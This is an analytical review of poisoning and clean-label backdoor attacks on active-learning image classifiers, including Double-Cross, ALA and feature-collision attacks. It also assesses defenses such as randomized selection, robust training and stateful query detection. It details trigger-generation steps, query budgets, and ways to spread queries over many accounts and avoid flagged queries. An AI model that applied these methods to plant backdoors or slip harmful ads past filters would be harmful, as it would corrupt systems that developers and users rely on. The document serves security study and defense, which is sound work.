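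If both classes are equally likely and the estimated accuracies are 0.90 and 0.84, the expected utility is 0.87. The attacker would prefer this candidate to one with an expected utility of 0.92. These estimates were rough because a support vector machine does not produce probabilities by itself, and the researchers had to fit them with only 10 additional labeled examples.

Uncertainty sampling picked the injected point every time. After 30 such rounds, injected points would be 14% of all items that had ever been in the pool (30 of 220) but 75% of the labeled set, because they would have received all 30 new labels. The attacker can therefore do damage just by using up the labeling budget, even if every label is correct.

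On the synthetic data, the attack reduced accuracy for about the first 15 labels, averaged over 10 trials, and then the classifier recovered. In one trial, the injected points had visibly tilted the classifier's line after nine labels. Once the line was nearly right, the injected points may have helped, because a correct label for a point on the current line shows which side of the true boundary that point is on, much like the probes in the threshold search above. The 10 trials used different starting examples from the same 210 points, so they don't show how much the result would vary with new data.

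The attack did more harm on images. The researchers trained the same kind of classifier to distinguish handwritten fives from sixes, using 784 pixels as features, and again started with 10 labeled examples and a pool of 190. Of the selection rules they tested, uncertainty sampling performed best without the attack and worst with it, and learning slowed much more than it had in two dimensions. This fits the counting argument, since about 30 correct labels can fix a misplaced line in a plane but leave most of a 784-dimensional boundary undetermined.

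The labels in the digit experiment are harder to call honest. The annotator was another linear support vector machine, trained on the whole dataset. It labeled every real image correctly, but some of the injected images looked like a five and a six on top of each other, and it had to label each one a five or a six. A person might have refused to label them, as David J. Miller and colleagues suggested in criticizing the 2014 attack. The experiment shows that an attacker can slow learning even when the annotator labels every real digit correctly, but it doesn't show that human annotators would have labeled the injected images.

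The attacker also still knew the labeled set, the pool and the current boundary, and it could add an item after every retraining. An outsider would normally have none of this information or access. The researchers no longer assumed that the attacker knew the true distribution, but they still assumed that it knew the classifier in every round, an assumption they had criticized in the 2014 paper.

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio and colleagues, 2012) defends its assumption that the attacker knows the training data as generally unrealistic but useful for finding the worst case. The researchers added that a real attacker could use a substitute dataset from the same source. That would probably work less well early in active learning, because two classifiers trained on different sets of 10 examples can have quite different boundaries, and a point on one boundary may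 be far from the other.

### Mixing selection rules as a defense

The attack works so well because the learner always picks the item closest to its decision boundary. David J. Miller and colleagues therefore had the learner choose its selection rule at random in each round. With probability p, it picked the item with the highest expected utility, and otherwise it used uncertainty sampling. They also described a version that replaced expected utility with a random choice of item.

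With p at 0.75, the learner uses uncertainty sampling in about a quarter of the rounds, so the attacker would get about 8 of 30 labels instead of all 30. The expected-utility rounds are unlikely to add many more, since the attacker chooses to inject items with low expected utility. The results on the digits follow.

| Selection rule | Without the attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty sampling only | Best | Worst |
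| Expected utility only | Fastest improvement at first, then a poorer final boundary | Same pattern |
| Random choice only | Did poorly | Did well |
| Mixed, p from 0.25 to 0.75 | Little difference between values of p | Better as p increased |

Using expected utility alone worked poorly because it tended to select many items from one class. The researchers also wanted to keep some uncertainty sampling because it is good at finding classes that nobody has labeled yet. In the 2019 review, David J. Miller and colleagues suggested choosing at random among several rules that developers might want anyway, such as picking the most uncertain item, the most unusual item, or the item most likely to belong to a category of interest.

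The test favored the defense because the attacker chose the items that the expected-utility rule was least likely to pick. An attacker who knew about the mixture could look for items that score reasonably well under both rules.

Mixing may also do little against a backdoor, which needs far fewer labels than an attack meant to use up the budget. In the earlier example, with 50 poisoned items and a budget of 1,000 labels, uncertainty sampling would still select 250 items if it were limited to a quarter of the batch. If the poisoned items all ranked among the 250 most uncertain, all of them would get labels. To keep them out, the developer would have to limit uncertainty sampling to a few dozen items and give up most of its benefit.

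### Small models, deep networks and triggers

None of these experiments included a trigger, but work on backdoors in small models helps explain what would happen if they had. Manoj and Blum (2021) proved in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* that a linear classifier can learn a backdoor if ordinary data leave some direction unused. In images of handwritten digits, for example, a corner pixel may always be black. The classifier can then give that pixel any weight without changing its answer on ordinary images. If a positive score means "six", an image of a five might score −3. With a weight of 10 on the corner pixel, brightening it from 0 to 1 raises the score to 7, and the classifier labels the image a six.

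The two-dimensional example has no such spare direction, because ordinary points can fall anywhere in the plane. Any line other than the correct one misclassifies some of them, so a backdoor would lower accuracy. This makes the example a poor guide to how well an attacker could hide a backdoor in an image classifier.

Manoj and Blum also proved that a backdoor attack can succeed when poisoned examples are a tiny share of the training data, provided that there are enough of them in total. However, their attacker uses false labels, which force a classifier that fits all its training data to rely on the trigger. If the labels were correct, the classifier might ignore the trigger.

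Uncertainty sampling could make a correctly labeled trigger easier to learn, because it selects the kind of hard images that Turner and colleagues had to create. A support vector machine's usual training loss is max(0, 1 − s), where s is the item's score in favor of its correct class. An image with a score of 3 has no loss, so a trigger on it has no effect on training. An image on the boundary has a score of 0 and a loss of 1, which the model can reduce by using the trigger.

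Whether a small model learns the trigger also depends on its training settings. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2021) tested triggers on several two-class problems, including one with 1,500 training images of the digits 1 and 7. A stronger penalty on model complexity could prevent the backdoor while accuracy on clean images remained high. The size of the trigger and the poisoned share of the training set also mattered, and the same factors affected deep networks. A backdoor that fails in one linear classifier might therefore succeed in a more flexible model, or in the same classifier with a weaker penalty.

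Experiments on small classifiers are most informative about which items the learner selects for labeling. They show that an attacker who can place items on the decision boundary can use up most of the labeling budget, even if every label is correct. But the common uncertainty rules select different items only when there are more than two classes, so these two-class experiments can't show what happens when the attacker guesses the wrong rule.

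Experiments on small classifiers also make the attack look easier to spot than it is in deep networks. The linear digit classifier was uncertain about images that looked strange to a person. Müller and Böttinger (2021), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning*, attacked systems that use a large pretrained network to turn images into features. Small changes to the input were enough to make active learners select almost only the attacker's images. Zhi and colleagues later combined such changes with triggers and reached attack success rates of up to 94%.

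## Simulated attack by an outsider who can submit images and query the model

The attackers in the small-classifier experiments could see the model after every round, and none of them used a trigger. *Double-Cross Attacks* (Sanchez Vicarte, Wang and Fletcher, 2021) simulates an outsider who tries to plant a backdoor without seeing inside the model. The outsider only uploads images and looks at how the system classifies them, which users of many websites can do.

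In the example used to explain the Double-Cross attack, the target is a filter that blocks unacceptable advertisements, such as racist ones. The attacker uploads harmless ads, each with a faint pattern added. The system finds some of them hard to classify and sends them to annotators, who correctly label them "acceptable". After retraining, the model associates the pattern with acceptable ads. The attacker can then add the pattern to a racist ad to get it past the filter, and can reuse the pattern on any number of other ads. The attack's name refers to manipulating both the learning algorithm and the annotators.

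### The outsider's access

The attacker can submit unlabeled images and query the deployed model, but doesn't know its architecture or parameters and cannot tamper with the labels or the training process. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues assume that everything on the developer's side is trustworthy, including the annotators. They tested two versions of the attacker.

| | Grey-box version | Black-box version |
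|---|---|---|
| What a query returns | The model's confidence in every class | The predicted class only |
| Acquisition function | Known to the attacker | Unknown |
| Sign that the system will select an image | A small margin between the top two classes | A wrong answer |

This attacker has less control than the one in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, whose poisoned images all went into training. This attacker also needs a finished model that outsiders can query, whereas the other prepared everything in advance with a substitute model. A company that trains on its customers' photographs but never shows them a prediction would not be exposed to this form of the attack. An ad filter is exposed because it accepts or rejects each upload, but that decision gives only black-box access. The grey-box version needs a service that returns confidence scores.

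### Making a trigger that the system will select

The trigger has to make the model uncertain enough that the acquisition function selects the image, yet be faint enough that annotators still give the image its true label. The model also has to learn the trigger. A stronger pattern helps with selection and learning but is easier for annotators to notice.

Older triggers were not designed to get images selected for labeling. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues point out that a model will probably still confidently classify a picture of a cat with a small square in the corner as a cat. The system would then never send the picture for labeling.

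They therefore trained a generator, a second neural network that produces trigger patterns, by repeating these steps:

1. The generator turns random numbers into a pattern.
2. The attacker measures the size of the pattern. If it is outside an allowed range, the generator receives a stealth penalty and the attacker does not query the model.
3. If the size is acceptable, the attacker adds the pattern to an image that really belongs to the chosen class and submits the result as a query.
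4. The generator receives a selection penalty if the answer suggests that the system would not select the image.
5. The attacker adjusts the generator to reduce the penalties.

The measure of size is the L2 norm:

Size of the pattern = √(sum of the squared changes to all pixel values)

For ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, the allowed range was 10 to 30. The upper limit keeps the pattern faint, and the lower limit stops the generator from avoiding the stealth penalty by producing no pattern. The attacker can choose both limits by looking at the altered images, without querying the model.

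The selection penalty differs between the two versions:

- Grey-box: 100 × the margin, p₁ − p₂.
- Black-box: 10 if the model gives the correct class, and 0 if it gives any other.

Suppose the attacker adds a pattern to a photograph of a Rottweiler, and the model's top two probabilities are 0.60 for "Rottweiler" and 0.35 for another breed. The grey-box penalty is 25. If a new pattern changes the probabilities to 0.45 and 0.43, the penalty falls to 2, so the attacker knows the change helped. The black-box penalty is 10 in both cases, because "Rottweiler" is still the model's answer.

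The black-box version assumes that a model is usually uncertain about images it gets wrong, which isn't always true. If the model gives a Rottweiler photograph a 95% chance of being a different breed, the black-box penalty is 0, but the margin is at least 0.90 and the system would not select the image. The opposite error, in which the model classifies an image correctly but with low confidence, does less harm because the system may still select the image. To work with so little information, the researchers adapted an existing method for fooling classifiers, which tries many small variations of an image and uses the model's outputs to estimate which changes help.

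The attacker adds up the stealth penalties in a batch but averages the selection penalties. One strange-looking image might alert an annotator, whereas if the system fails to select a few planted images, the attacker can submit more.

No penalty enforces the third requirement, that the model learn the trigger. The attacker relies on putting the same pattern on every planted image, all from the same class. Low confidence also helps, because it makes the model's corrections larger. The generator's training rewards patterns that make images of the attacker's class look less like that class, so if the same pattern later makes other images look like members of the class, the model almost certainly learned the association during retraining.

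### How often the attack worked

The researchers attacked networks they had already trained on the full labeled datasets. They simulated retraining by making repeated passes through the original training data and the planted images that met the selection rule. Each pass counted as one round, and the model saw each planted image only once. They tested 30 target classes across ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of street photographs of house-number digits.

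On ImageNet, the attack success rate was above 90% in the best cases, and the model lost no accuracy on ordinary images. Poisoned images made up less than 0.1% of the training data. One experiment used 778 among about 1.2 million, or 0.06%. But ImageNet has only about 1,300 images per class, so adding 778 poisoned images to the ordinary ones in the attacker's class would make them about 37% of that class. Similarly, in Chen and colleagues' face recognition attack, the poisoned images were a tiny share of the dataset but a substantial share of one person's photographs.

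With Rottweiler as the attacker's class, planting 512 poisoned images in one round gave a reasonably high success rate, and planting 256 gave a lower one. Planting 256 in each of two rounds worked better than planting 512 at once. In a test with toy terriers, a fainter trigger also reached high success rates when the attack continued for more rounds. Limiting how many images each person can submit per round would therefore slow the attack, but it might not stop a patient attacker.

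On the two smaller datasets, the researchers reported only the black-box version, which they ran for 50 rounds. The average success rate was 67.67% on CIFAR-10 and 48.14% on SVHN. Results varied a lot between classes.

| Attacker's class | Attack success rate | Poisoned images over 50 rounds | Share of the class's training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, airplane | 84.94% | 1,760 | 0.70% |
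| CIFAR-10, truck | 70.69% | 500 | 0.20% |
| CIFAR-10, deer | 67.63% | 972 | 0.39% |
| SVHN, digit 1 | 67.19% | 17,271 | 2.5% |
| SVHN, digit 5 | 54.35% | 14,385 | 4.2% |
| SVHN, digit 2 | 53.28% | 13,593 | 2.6% |

The number of poisoned images doesn't explain these differences. The truck attack used about half as many as the deer attack and worked slightly better, and the SVHN attacks used far more than any of the CIFAR-10 attacks but mostly did worse. One possible reason the SVHN attacks did worse is that the researchers chose the settings for both datasets by searching on a single CIFAR-10 class, cats. The SVHN attacks might improve with settings of their own. The researchers also found small images harder to attack in general. A small image has fewer pixels over which to spread a faint pattern.

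The depth of the network made no clear difference to the success rate. On four CIFAR-10 networks of increasing depth, the rates were 82%, 73%, 64% and 78%. The researchers trained a new generator for each network, so these figures don't show whether a trigger made for one network would work on another.

Discarding each planted image after use was a cautious choice, because labeled items usually stay in the training set, which would give the model more chances to learn the trigger. However, once the model associates the trigger with "Rottweiler", it should become more confident about Rottweiler photographs that carry it, so fewer of them would qualify for labeling. The attacker might then have difficulty strengthening a weak backdoor.

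### A fixed threshold and a brighter trigger

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues simulated stream-based selection, in which any image with a margin below 0.3 went to the annotators. They argue that the attack could also work on a pool, but a fixed threshold is easier for an attacker to satisfy.

Suppose a pool of 10,000 images contains 2,000 ordinary ones with margins below 0.3, and the budget covers 1,000 labels. A planted image with a margin of 0.29 would pass the fixed threshold, but it would rank behind nearly 2,000 ordinary images in the pool and receive no label. The grey-box attacker can push the margin closer to zero, since the penalty keeps falling until the top two classes are tied. The black-box attacker has no direct way to do this, so the black-box results are less likely than the grey-box results to carry over to a pool.

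A threshold also doesn't limit how many images are selected. If half of the attacker's images qualify, submitting twice as many gets twice as many labeled. This weakens the randomized selection that David J. Miller and colleagues proposed, because the attacker can send more images to replace those dropped at random. However, a developer with a fixed threshold would notice the labeling bill rise.

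The threshold of 0.3 was fairly strict. In June 2020, the default on Amazon's SageMaker, a commercial platform with a data labeling service, was 0.5, which lets more images through. All the planted images that the researchers tried there qualified, and paid annotators gave nearly all of them the intended labels. SageMaker also used the margin rule by default, so an attacker who knew which service a developer used could make a good guess at its selection rule. The grey-box attack might be less effective if the guess were wrong, but the researchers left that question to future work.

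The reported success rates also depend on making the trigger brighter after training. The researchers multiplied the generator's pattern by a larger factor for the test images than for the planted images. In some of the Rottweiler experiments, the factor was 2.5 in training and up to 7.5 at test time. Barni and colleagues had used the same technique with their wave pattern. The technique works because annotators see only the planted images, so the trigger doesn't have to escape their notice at test time.

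On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the trigger was only 1.5 times as strong at test time as in training, and the researchers kept its size below 16% of the size of an average image, measured in the same way. The smaller increase may be another reason for the lower success rates on these datasets.

If only a program approves ads, an attacker can use a brighter trigger with little added risk at that stage. The trigger's visibility would matter more if a person checked a sample of approved ads or if viewers could report them.

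### Are half a million queries realistic?

To train a generator, the researchers sent at most about 520,000 queries to the victim model. The actual number was somewhat lower because patterns of the wrong size never reached the model. On a paid prediction service, 520,000 queries would cost about $52 at the rate in Chandrasekaran and colleagues' model-stealing study, which was about $0.10 per thousand.

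Per-account limits are a larger obstacle. X, formerly Twitter, allows 2,400 posts a day per account (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025, *Rewriting the Budget*). At that rate, one account would need 217 days to make 520,000 queries. The developer would probably retrain the model long before then, so the attacker would be tuning the trigger to a changing model. To finish within a week, the attacker would need about 31 accounts, which is feasible for an organized group.

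On a content filter, some queries also carry a penalty. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, distinguish between queries that a filter flags as bad and queries that it lets through. They propose measuring the attacker's cost as:

Cost = total queries × basic cost per query + flagged queries × extra cost per flagged query

Debenedetti and colleagues estimate that a flagged query costs an attacker 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one. They base this on rules such as Meta's. Under its published rules, an account cannot post for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten. Meta also lets users put up to 1,000 photographs in an album.

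This is a serious problem for the black-box attack in the researchers' own example. The attacker submits harmless ads and looks for patterns that make the model answer incorrectly. The filter has only two answers, so every wrong answer about a harmless ad is a flag. As the generator gets better at finding these patterns, the attacker collects more violations. If the filter flagged only 1% of 520,000 queries, the attacker would collect 5,200 violations and, at seven per account, need more than 700 accounts. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critique of research on fooling classifiers, argues that even a few hundred flagged queries would be enough to alert defenders.

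A grey-box attacker could avoid most of these flags. With two classes, a margin below 0.3 means the more likely class has a probability below 65%. The attacker could therefore look for patterns that leave the filter between 50% and 65% confident that an ad is acceptable, so that the ad gets through and still qualifies for labeling. The penalty also doesn't arise on ImageNet, where mistaking a Rottweiler for another breed doesn't affect the person who submitted the picture. The black-box experiments are therefore better evidence about services that sort ordinary photographs than about filters that punish users.

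The developer might also notice that the queries resemble one another. The limit of 520,000 queries matches 400 training passes over 1,300 images, about the number in one ImageNet class, which suggests that the model could receive hundreds of altered copies of each photograph. Some defenses store past queries and compare each new one with them. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) reports that one of these, Blacklight, cut the success rate of leading black-box attacks to as low as 0%. Those attacks were designed to fool a fixed model, but the Double-Cross generator, like them, learns from many similar queries.

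Such defenses have weaknesses. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) notes that some attacks have bypassed Blacklight, and that a series of stills from a security camera could trigger a false alarm. It also describes a defense that looks for accounts with many queries near the model's decision boundary. A Double-Cross attacker would have trouble avoiding this defense, because planted images have to be near the boundary to get labels. However, someone who contributes useful new data to an active learning system may look much like an attacker.

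### Ways to use fewer queries

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues tried stopping the generator's training early. The victim model could still learn the resulting triggers, but they were often easier to see. Some runs produced a good, faint trigger with few queries, but this depended heavily on the generator's random starting point. An attacker could start several short runs and keep the best trigger, judging faintness by eye.

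A related technique queries the network only once or twice about each image. In *You Only Query Once*, Willmott, Sahu and colleagues (2021) looked for a single pattern that would make a network misclassify almost any image, and moved on to new images as they refined the pattern. To make the search easier, they designed a small square and tiled it across the whole picture. On an ImageNet network of the same design as the one in the Double-Cross experiments, their patterns produced the attacker's chosen answer more than 20% of the time with one query per image, and 66% with two.

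An attacker might adapt this method to look for small margins instead of wrong answers. That would make it harder for a developer to catch the attacker by comparing queries, although a limit on the total number of queries would still apply. The method requires confidence scores, so it would help only the grey-box version. The attacker would also need a large supply of different images.

An attacker who can keep trying may not need a backdoor. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues argue that attacks on a finished model usually need a new calculation for each image, whereas a trigger works on all of them. But Willmott and colleagues used a reusable pattern that worked two-thirds of the time without any poisoned training data. The backdoor had a higher success rate in its best cases, although the two studies altered their images in different ways, so the figures are not directly comparable. A backdoor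 may also last longer in a system that keeps learning, because retraining could remove the accidental weakness that a reusable pattern exploits, while further poisoned images can strengthen a backdoor.

The later attack by Zhi and colleagues needs no queries because the attacker has the model's parameters. Few outsiders would have these unless the developer had published the model or started from a public one.

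### Defenses and the need for new data

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues tested one defense, adversarially robust training. The developer trains the model on images with small changes designed to mislead it, so that it learns to ignore changes up to a certain size. In principle, the model should then ignore a faint trigger.

The researchers started with a robust CIFAR-10 model that others had published and used robust training in every later round. With the trigger at 0.75 times the generator's output, the attack success rate was 15.5% after 50 rounds. With the trigger at full strength, it was 23.2% after 20 rounds, and the researchers thought more rounds could raise it by another 1 to 10 points. Without the defense, the average attack success rate was 67.67%.

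They concluded that robust training makes the attack harder but does not prevent it. A success rate of 15.5% could still be useful to an attacker who can upload the same content many times. How much of that rate comes from the backdoor depends on which images the test included. A model with 90% accuracy and no backdoor would misclassify about 1% of images from the other nine classes as any given class, if its errors were evenly spread. If the test also included images that really belong to the attacker's class, the baseline would be about 10%, and 15.5% would be a weak result.

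The defense also lowers accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, from 95% for a standard model to 90% for the robust one. Protecting against changes twice as large would lower it to 81%. The attacker can respond with a stronger trigger, and the triggers in this test were already somewhat visible. The researchers did not try the defense on ImageNet, because the published robust model for that dataset lost at least 20% of its accuracy.

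Many backdoor defenses remove strange-looking images before the model trains on them. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues argue that this conflicts with the purpose of active learning, which is to find data that the model doesn't yet handle well. The conflict is sharpest when a developer uses active learning to keep a deployed model up to date. As Zhi and colleagues describe, the new data often differ from the original training data, and the developer wants labels for the images that differ. A filter that rejects everything unfamiliar would remove those images, so the model wouldn't adapt to the new data.

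Suppose a hospital buys a new scanner that leaves a faint texture on every image. An anomaly detector could flag these scans as containing a trigger, because they share a pattern that the old data lack. If the detector removes them, the model never learns to read scans from the new machine.

This argument concerns filters in general, and the researchers did not measure how much useful data a particular filter would discard. It applies most strongly to a filter that examines each image separately before labeling. Once images are labeled, the developer can also check whether a pattern is tied to one label. The scanner's texture would appear on scans of both healthy and sick patients, while a Double-Cross trigger appears only on images with one label, so the developer could set aside a group of images that share a faint pattern and nearly all have the same label. This check would use some of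 the labeling budget, and it would give false alarms if, for example, the hospital used the new scanner only for its sickest patients.

Defenses applied after training avoid the conflict because they discard no training data. The developer can look for signs of a backdoor in the finished model, or slightly alter each incoming image in the hope of destroying a trigger. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues thought faint triggers might make some of these methods less effective. But the attacker brightens the trigger at test time, which could make it easier for a program to detect in incoming images. Brightening it less to avoid detection would probably lower the attack success rate.

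## Simulated attack by someone who holds a copy of the model

The Double-Cross attacker sent the victim model up to half a million images to find the ones that produced uncertain predictions. An attacker with a copy of the model can find them without querying the victim model. Zhi and colleagues simulated that attacker with a method called ALA, and measured how often the acquisition function picked the poisoned images and how well the backdoor then worked. ALA raised both figures considerably in most of their tests, but only when the attacker had the developer's own model.

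### What the attacker has and can reach

In the ALA scenario, a developer has deployed an accurate model and wants to adapt it to new data that look different from the original training data. The attacker has the model's architecture and parameters just before the developer selects images for labeling, and can alter some of the new images before they enter the pool. The attacker cannot see the original training data, change any labels or interfere with the annotators.

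Zhi and colleagues consider this realistic because outsiders can reach newly arriving data more easily than the original training set. They add that a working, deployed model is a more worthwhile target than a poorly trained one, whose predictions are already unreliable. These are good reasons to poison new data, but they don't explain how an outsider would get the model's parameters. An outsider could get them if the developer shipped the model inside a phone app, or started from a public model and had not yet retrained it. Otherwise the attacker would probably have to be an insider or break into the developer's systems, and someone with that much access might have easier ways to plant a backdoor.

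### How ALA makes the images

The attacker starts with images that the model already finds difficult and makes them more so:

1. The attacker runs the pool through the model and ranks the images by entropy.
2. Starting from the most uncertain image, they look at each one and keep those that belong to their chosen class, until they have as many as they plan to poison.
3. For each of these images, they make 100 variants by adding noise, blurring, or changing the brightness or contrast.
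4. They add the trigger to every variant and calculate the model's entropy for each.
5. They keep the variant with the highest entropy, take the trigger off, and return to step 3 with that variant as the new starting image.

The researchers repeated the last three steps up to 15 times. They measured entropy with the trigger in place because the acquisition function would score the images that way. In the test on small pictures of clothing, the search raised the rate at which the entropy rule selected poisoned images from 2.0% to 62.2%.

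The researchers reused two existing clean-label attacks for the trigger: Barni and colleagues' wave pattern, and Turner and colleagues' small patches, which are added to images that the attacker has first made harder to classify.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Zhi and colleagues built their pool from the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set, so a poisoning rate of 0.5% means 50 images. The developer labeled 1% of the pool in each of ten rounds, or 1,000 images in all. The results below are for the wave trigger, averaged over all ten target classes.

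| Selection rule | Selection rate before the search | Selection rate after 15 steps | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.6% | 8.6% | 14.6% | 16.4% |
| Entropy | 29.1% | 89.4% | 29.7% | 43.7% |
| Margin | 14.6% | 35.5% | 21.0% | 30.0% |
| Least confidence | 28.5% | 95.8% | 27.1% | 48.2% |

The researchers also forced all 50 poisoned images into the first round of labeling, which gave an attack success rate of 46.0%. They call this an estimated upper bound, but the least-confidence result is slightly above it. The 46.0% rate is the same for every length of search, so the forced images probably had not gone through the search.

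With ten classes, a trigger that did nothing would have a success rate of about 10%. Relative to that baseline, the backdoor was weak under random selection and about five times as strong under entropy selection, where it still failed on more than half of the test images. At this poisoning rate, ALA nearly solved the attacker's problem of getting poisoned images selected, and the attack was limited by how much the model learned from 50 images.

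Under the entropy rule, the developer's first batch of 100 already contained about 45 of the 50 poisoned images, and the attack success rate after that round was 41.2%. The next 900 labels, nearly all for clean images, did not weaken the backdoor. An attacker would therefore need a copy of the model at only one moment, provided their images were in the pool before the next selection.

Preparing for the wrong selection rule can make the attack much weaker. ALA searches for high entropy, which also worked well against least confidence but much less well against the margin rule, probably because noise and blur spread the model's predictions over many classes. If the model gives one class a probability of 0.28 and each of the other nine 0.08, the entropy is about 2.18, close to the ten-class maximum of 2.30, but the margin is 0.20. An ordinary image with a probability of 0.5 for cat and 0.5 for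 dog has an entropy of only 0.69 and a margin of 0, so the margin rule would pick it first. On the clothing pictures, the margin rule picked only 11.8% of the images with the wave trigger, compared with 9.4% for random choice and 86.2% for entropy.

### The 94% figure and the two triggers

The paper's headline success rate of 94.0% comes from a test of the entropy rule on SVHN, a dataset of street photographs of house numbers, with the wave trigger and 1.0% of the pool poisoned. Random selection reached 84.4% in the same test because the wave is very easy for a network to learn on these photographs, so manipulating the selection added about ten percentage points. ALA's contribution is clearer at half the poisoning rate, where the success rate was 93.0% under entropy and 64.6% under random selection. Even this gap is uncertain, because the random results at that rate ranged from 51.1% to 74.0%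 depending on the number of search steps, which should make no difference when selection is random.

Zhi and colleagues conclude that the patch trigger is ineffective in active learning. That is right on SVHN, where the trigger's success rate stayed at about 10% even when they forced every poisoned image into training. The results on the other two datasets do not support this conclusion. These are the results at a poisoning rate of 1.0%, with the full search.

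| Dataset | Patch, all forced in | Patch, entropy rule | Wave, all forced in | Wave, entropy rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 66.6% | 33.8% | 60.3% | 48.1% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 47.6% | 22.4% | 31.5% | 34.2% |
| SVHN | 10.1% | 10.1% | 94.3% | 94.0% |

When every poisoned image went into training, the patch worked better than the wave on both CIFAR-10 and the clothing pictures. It did worse only when the selection rule chose which images to use. The entropy rule picked about 74% of the CIFAR-10 images with each trigger, so selection rates don't explain the change. The search's 15 rounds of noise and blur may have weakened the patch attack, since Turner and colleagues had found that heavy random noise on the training images weakened their trigger.

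For SVHN at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the paper reports selection rates that are identical for both triggers to the last decimal, including 100% under entropy. Two such different triggers are unlikely to produce the same results in every cell, so one set is probably a copying mistake.

### How closely the test matched the scenario

The attacker is assumed to have access to only some of the new images, but the method ranks the whole pool. This mismatch matters most for an attacker who intercepts other people's data. With access to a random tenth of the CIFAR-10 pool, they would have about 100 images of their chosen class rather than 1,000. To poison 50, they would have to use half of them, including many that the model found easy. An attacker who contributes their own photographs could instead rank a large private collection.

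The attacker also has to label images by hand. With ten equally common classes, finding 50 images of one class means looking through about 500, which is at most an afternoon's work. At a poisoning rate of 1.0%, the attacker has to look through about 1,000 images, as many as the developer pays to have labeled. With 1,000 equally common classes, finding 50 images of one class would mean looking through about 50,000. Contributors who took the photographs would already know what the photographs show.

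The pool was also unusual because the model's accuracy on it started at zero. The researchers applied a random corruption to each test image and tried again if the model still classified it correctly, until it was misclassified. A real stream of new data would include many images that the model gets right. This difference could distort the results in either direction. Clean images in this pool were harder than usual, so the poisoned ones had more competition for selection. But the poisoned images were also hard, which makes a trigger easier to learn.

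In the CIFAR-10 pool, the acquisition functions also gave the developer little benefit. With the wave trigger at 0.5% and the full search, accuracy on the clean pool images was 55.2% under entropy and 57.8% under random selection. A developer who noticed this could switch to random selection without losing accuracy. On the clothing pictures, accuracy was about two points higher under entropy than under random selection. Poisoning had no visible effect on accuracy in any of these tests, so monitoring accuracy would not have exposed the attack.

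Zhi and colleagues did not test their claim that human annotators cannot detect the poisoned images. The labels came from the original datasets, and nobody looked at the images as part of the experiment. The wave had an amplitude of 50. On the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, that lightens some stripes and darkens others by up to a fifth of the full range. The faint ramp that Barni and colleagues added to handwritten digits reached only 30. ALA also put the wave on images that the researchers had already corrupted, and then added more noise or blur. The images were only 32 pixels wide, and some annotators might have been unable to say what they showed.

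The first batch could also reveal the attack, because at a poisoning rate of 1.0%, about 73 of the first 100 CIFAR-10 images selected by the entropy rule would have belonged to the same class and carried the same stripes.

### Without the developer's own parameters

Zhi and colleagues also tried the attack with a substitute model, which is what most outsiders would have. The attacker prepared the images on one network, and the developer used another with a different architecture or a different random starting point. Both the selection rate and the attack success rate fell to about the level of random selection. Standard techniques for transferring attacks between models, such as preparing the images on several networks at once, didn't help. The researchers report this in a few sentences without figures, so readers can't tell how close the results were to random selection or how many pairs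 of models they tried.

Their explanation is that each network has its own decision boundaries, so even equally accurate networks disagree about which images are uncertain.

This seems to conflict with the black-box version of Double-Cross, which worked although the attacker knew nothing about the model's internals. One explanation is that Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues let their attacker query the victim, so the attacker could adjust the trigger using the victim's outputs. The ALA attacker with a substitute model got no information from the victim. If this explanation is right, an attacker needs to measure the victim's uncertainty, using either its parameters or queries.

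The two experiments differ in other ways that could also explain the results. In Double-Cross, an image only had to fall below a fixed margin of 0.3, no matter how many others did, whereas in ALA it had to rank in the top 1% of the pool to enter the first batch. Double-Cross also did not test whether its triggers would survive a change of model.

A direct test would be to run ALA through queries, and for the wave trigger this looks feasible. The search never uses the parameters themselves, only the entropy of the model's predictions, which a grey-box attacker can calculate from the confidence scores. For 50 images, it would take:

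50 images × 100 variants × 15 steps = 75,000 queries

Ranking the pool adds another 10,000 queries. The total is about a sixth of the Double-Cross maximum and would cost $8.50 at $0.10 per thousand queries. With five steps, the attack would need only 35,000 queries in total, and the entropy rule still picked 75.9% of the poisoned images. Zhi and colleagues did not report such a test, but the wave version of the attack probably requires less than their white-box label implies.

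### Knowing only part of the model

Müller and Böttinger showed that an attacker can sometimes succeed without querying the model or holding a full copy of it. Their attacker knew only the feature extractor, a public pretrained network that turns each image into a list of numbers. The developer left this network unchanged and trained a small classifier on top of it.

For each image x, the attacker looked for a small change δ that minimized:

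Distance between the features of (x + δ) and a list of zeros + β × size of δ

The constant β controls how strongly the calculation favors changes that are hard to see. The altered pictures still looked like birds, horses or dogs to a person, but the classifier received the same list of zeros for all of them. Because annotators gave these pictures different labels, the classifier's predictions for that input stayed uncertain, and it kept selecting more of them for labeling.

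The learner started with 20 labeled items and requested labels for 500 more from a pool that contained 500 poisoned ones. Across two image datasets and one spoken-command dataset, it picked 83% to 100% of the poisoned items, compared with 1.3% to 12.6% expected by chance. In the worst case, test accuracy fell from 86% to 35%.

An attacker doesn't need queries if they know the model's feature extractor, the part that processes the image, and the developer leaves it fixed. The attack stopped working when Müller and Böttinger retrained the extractor along with the classifier, which fits with ALA's failure on other networks. But retraining a large extractor takes many labeled examples, which a project that has just started active learning may not have.

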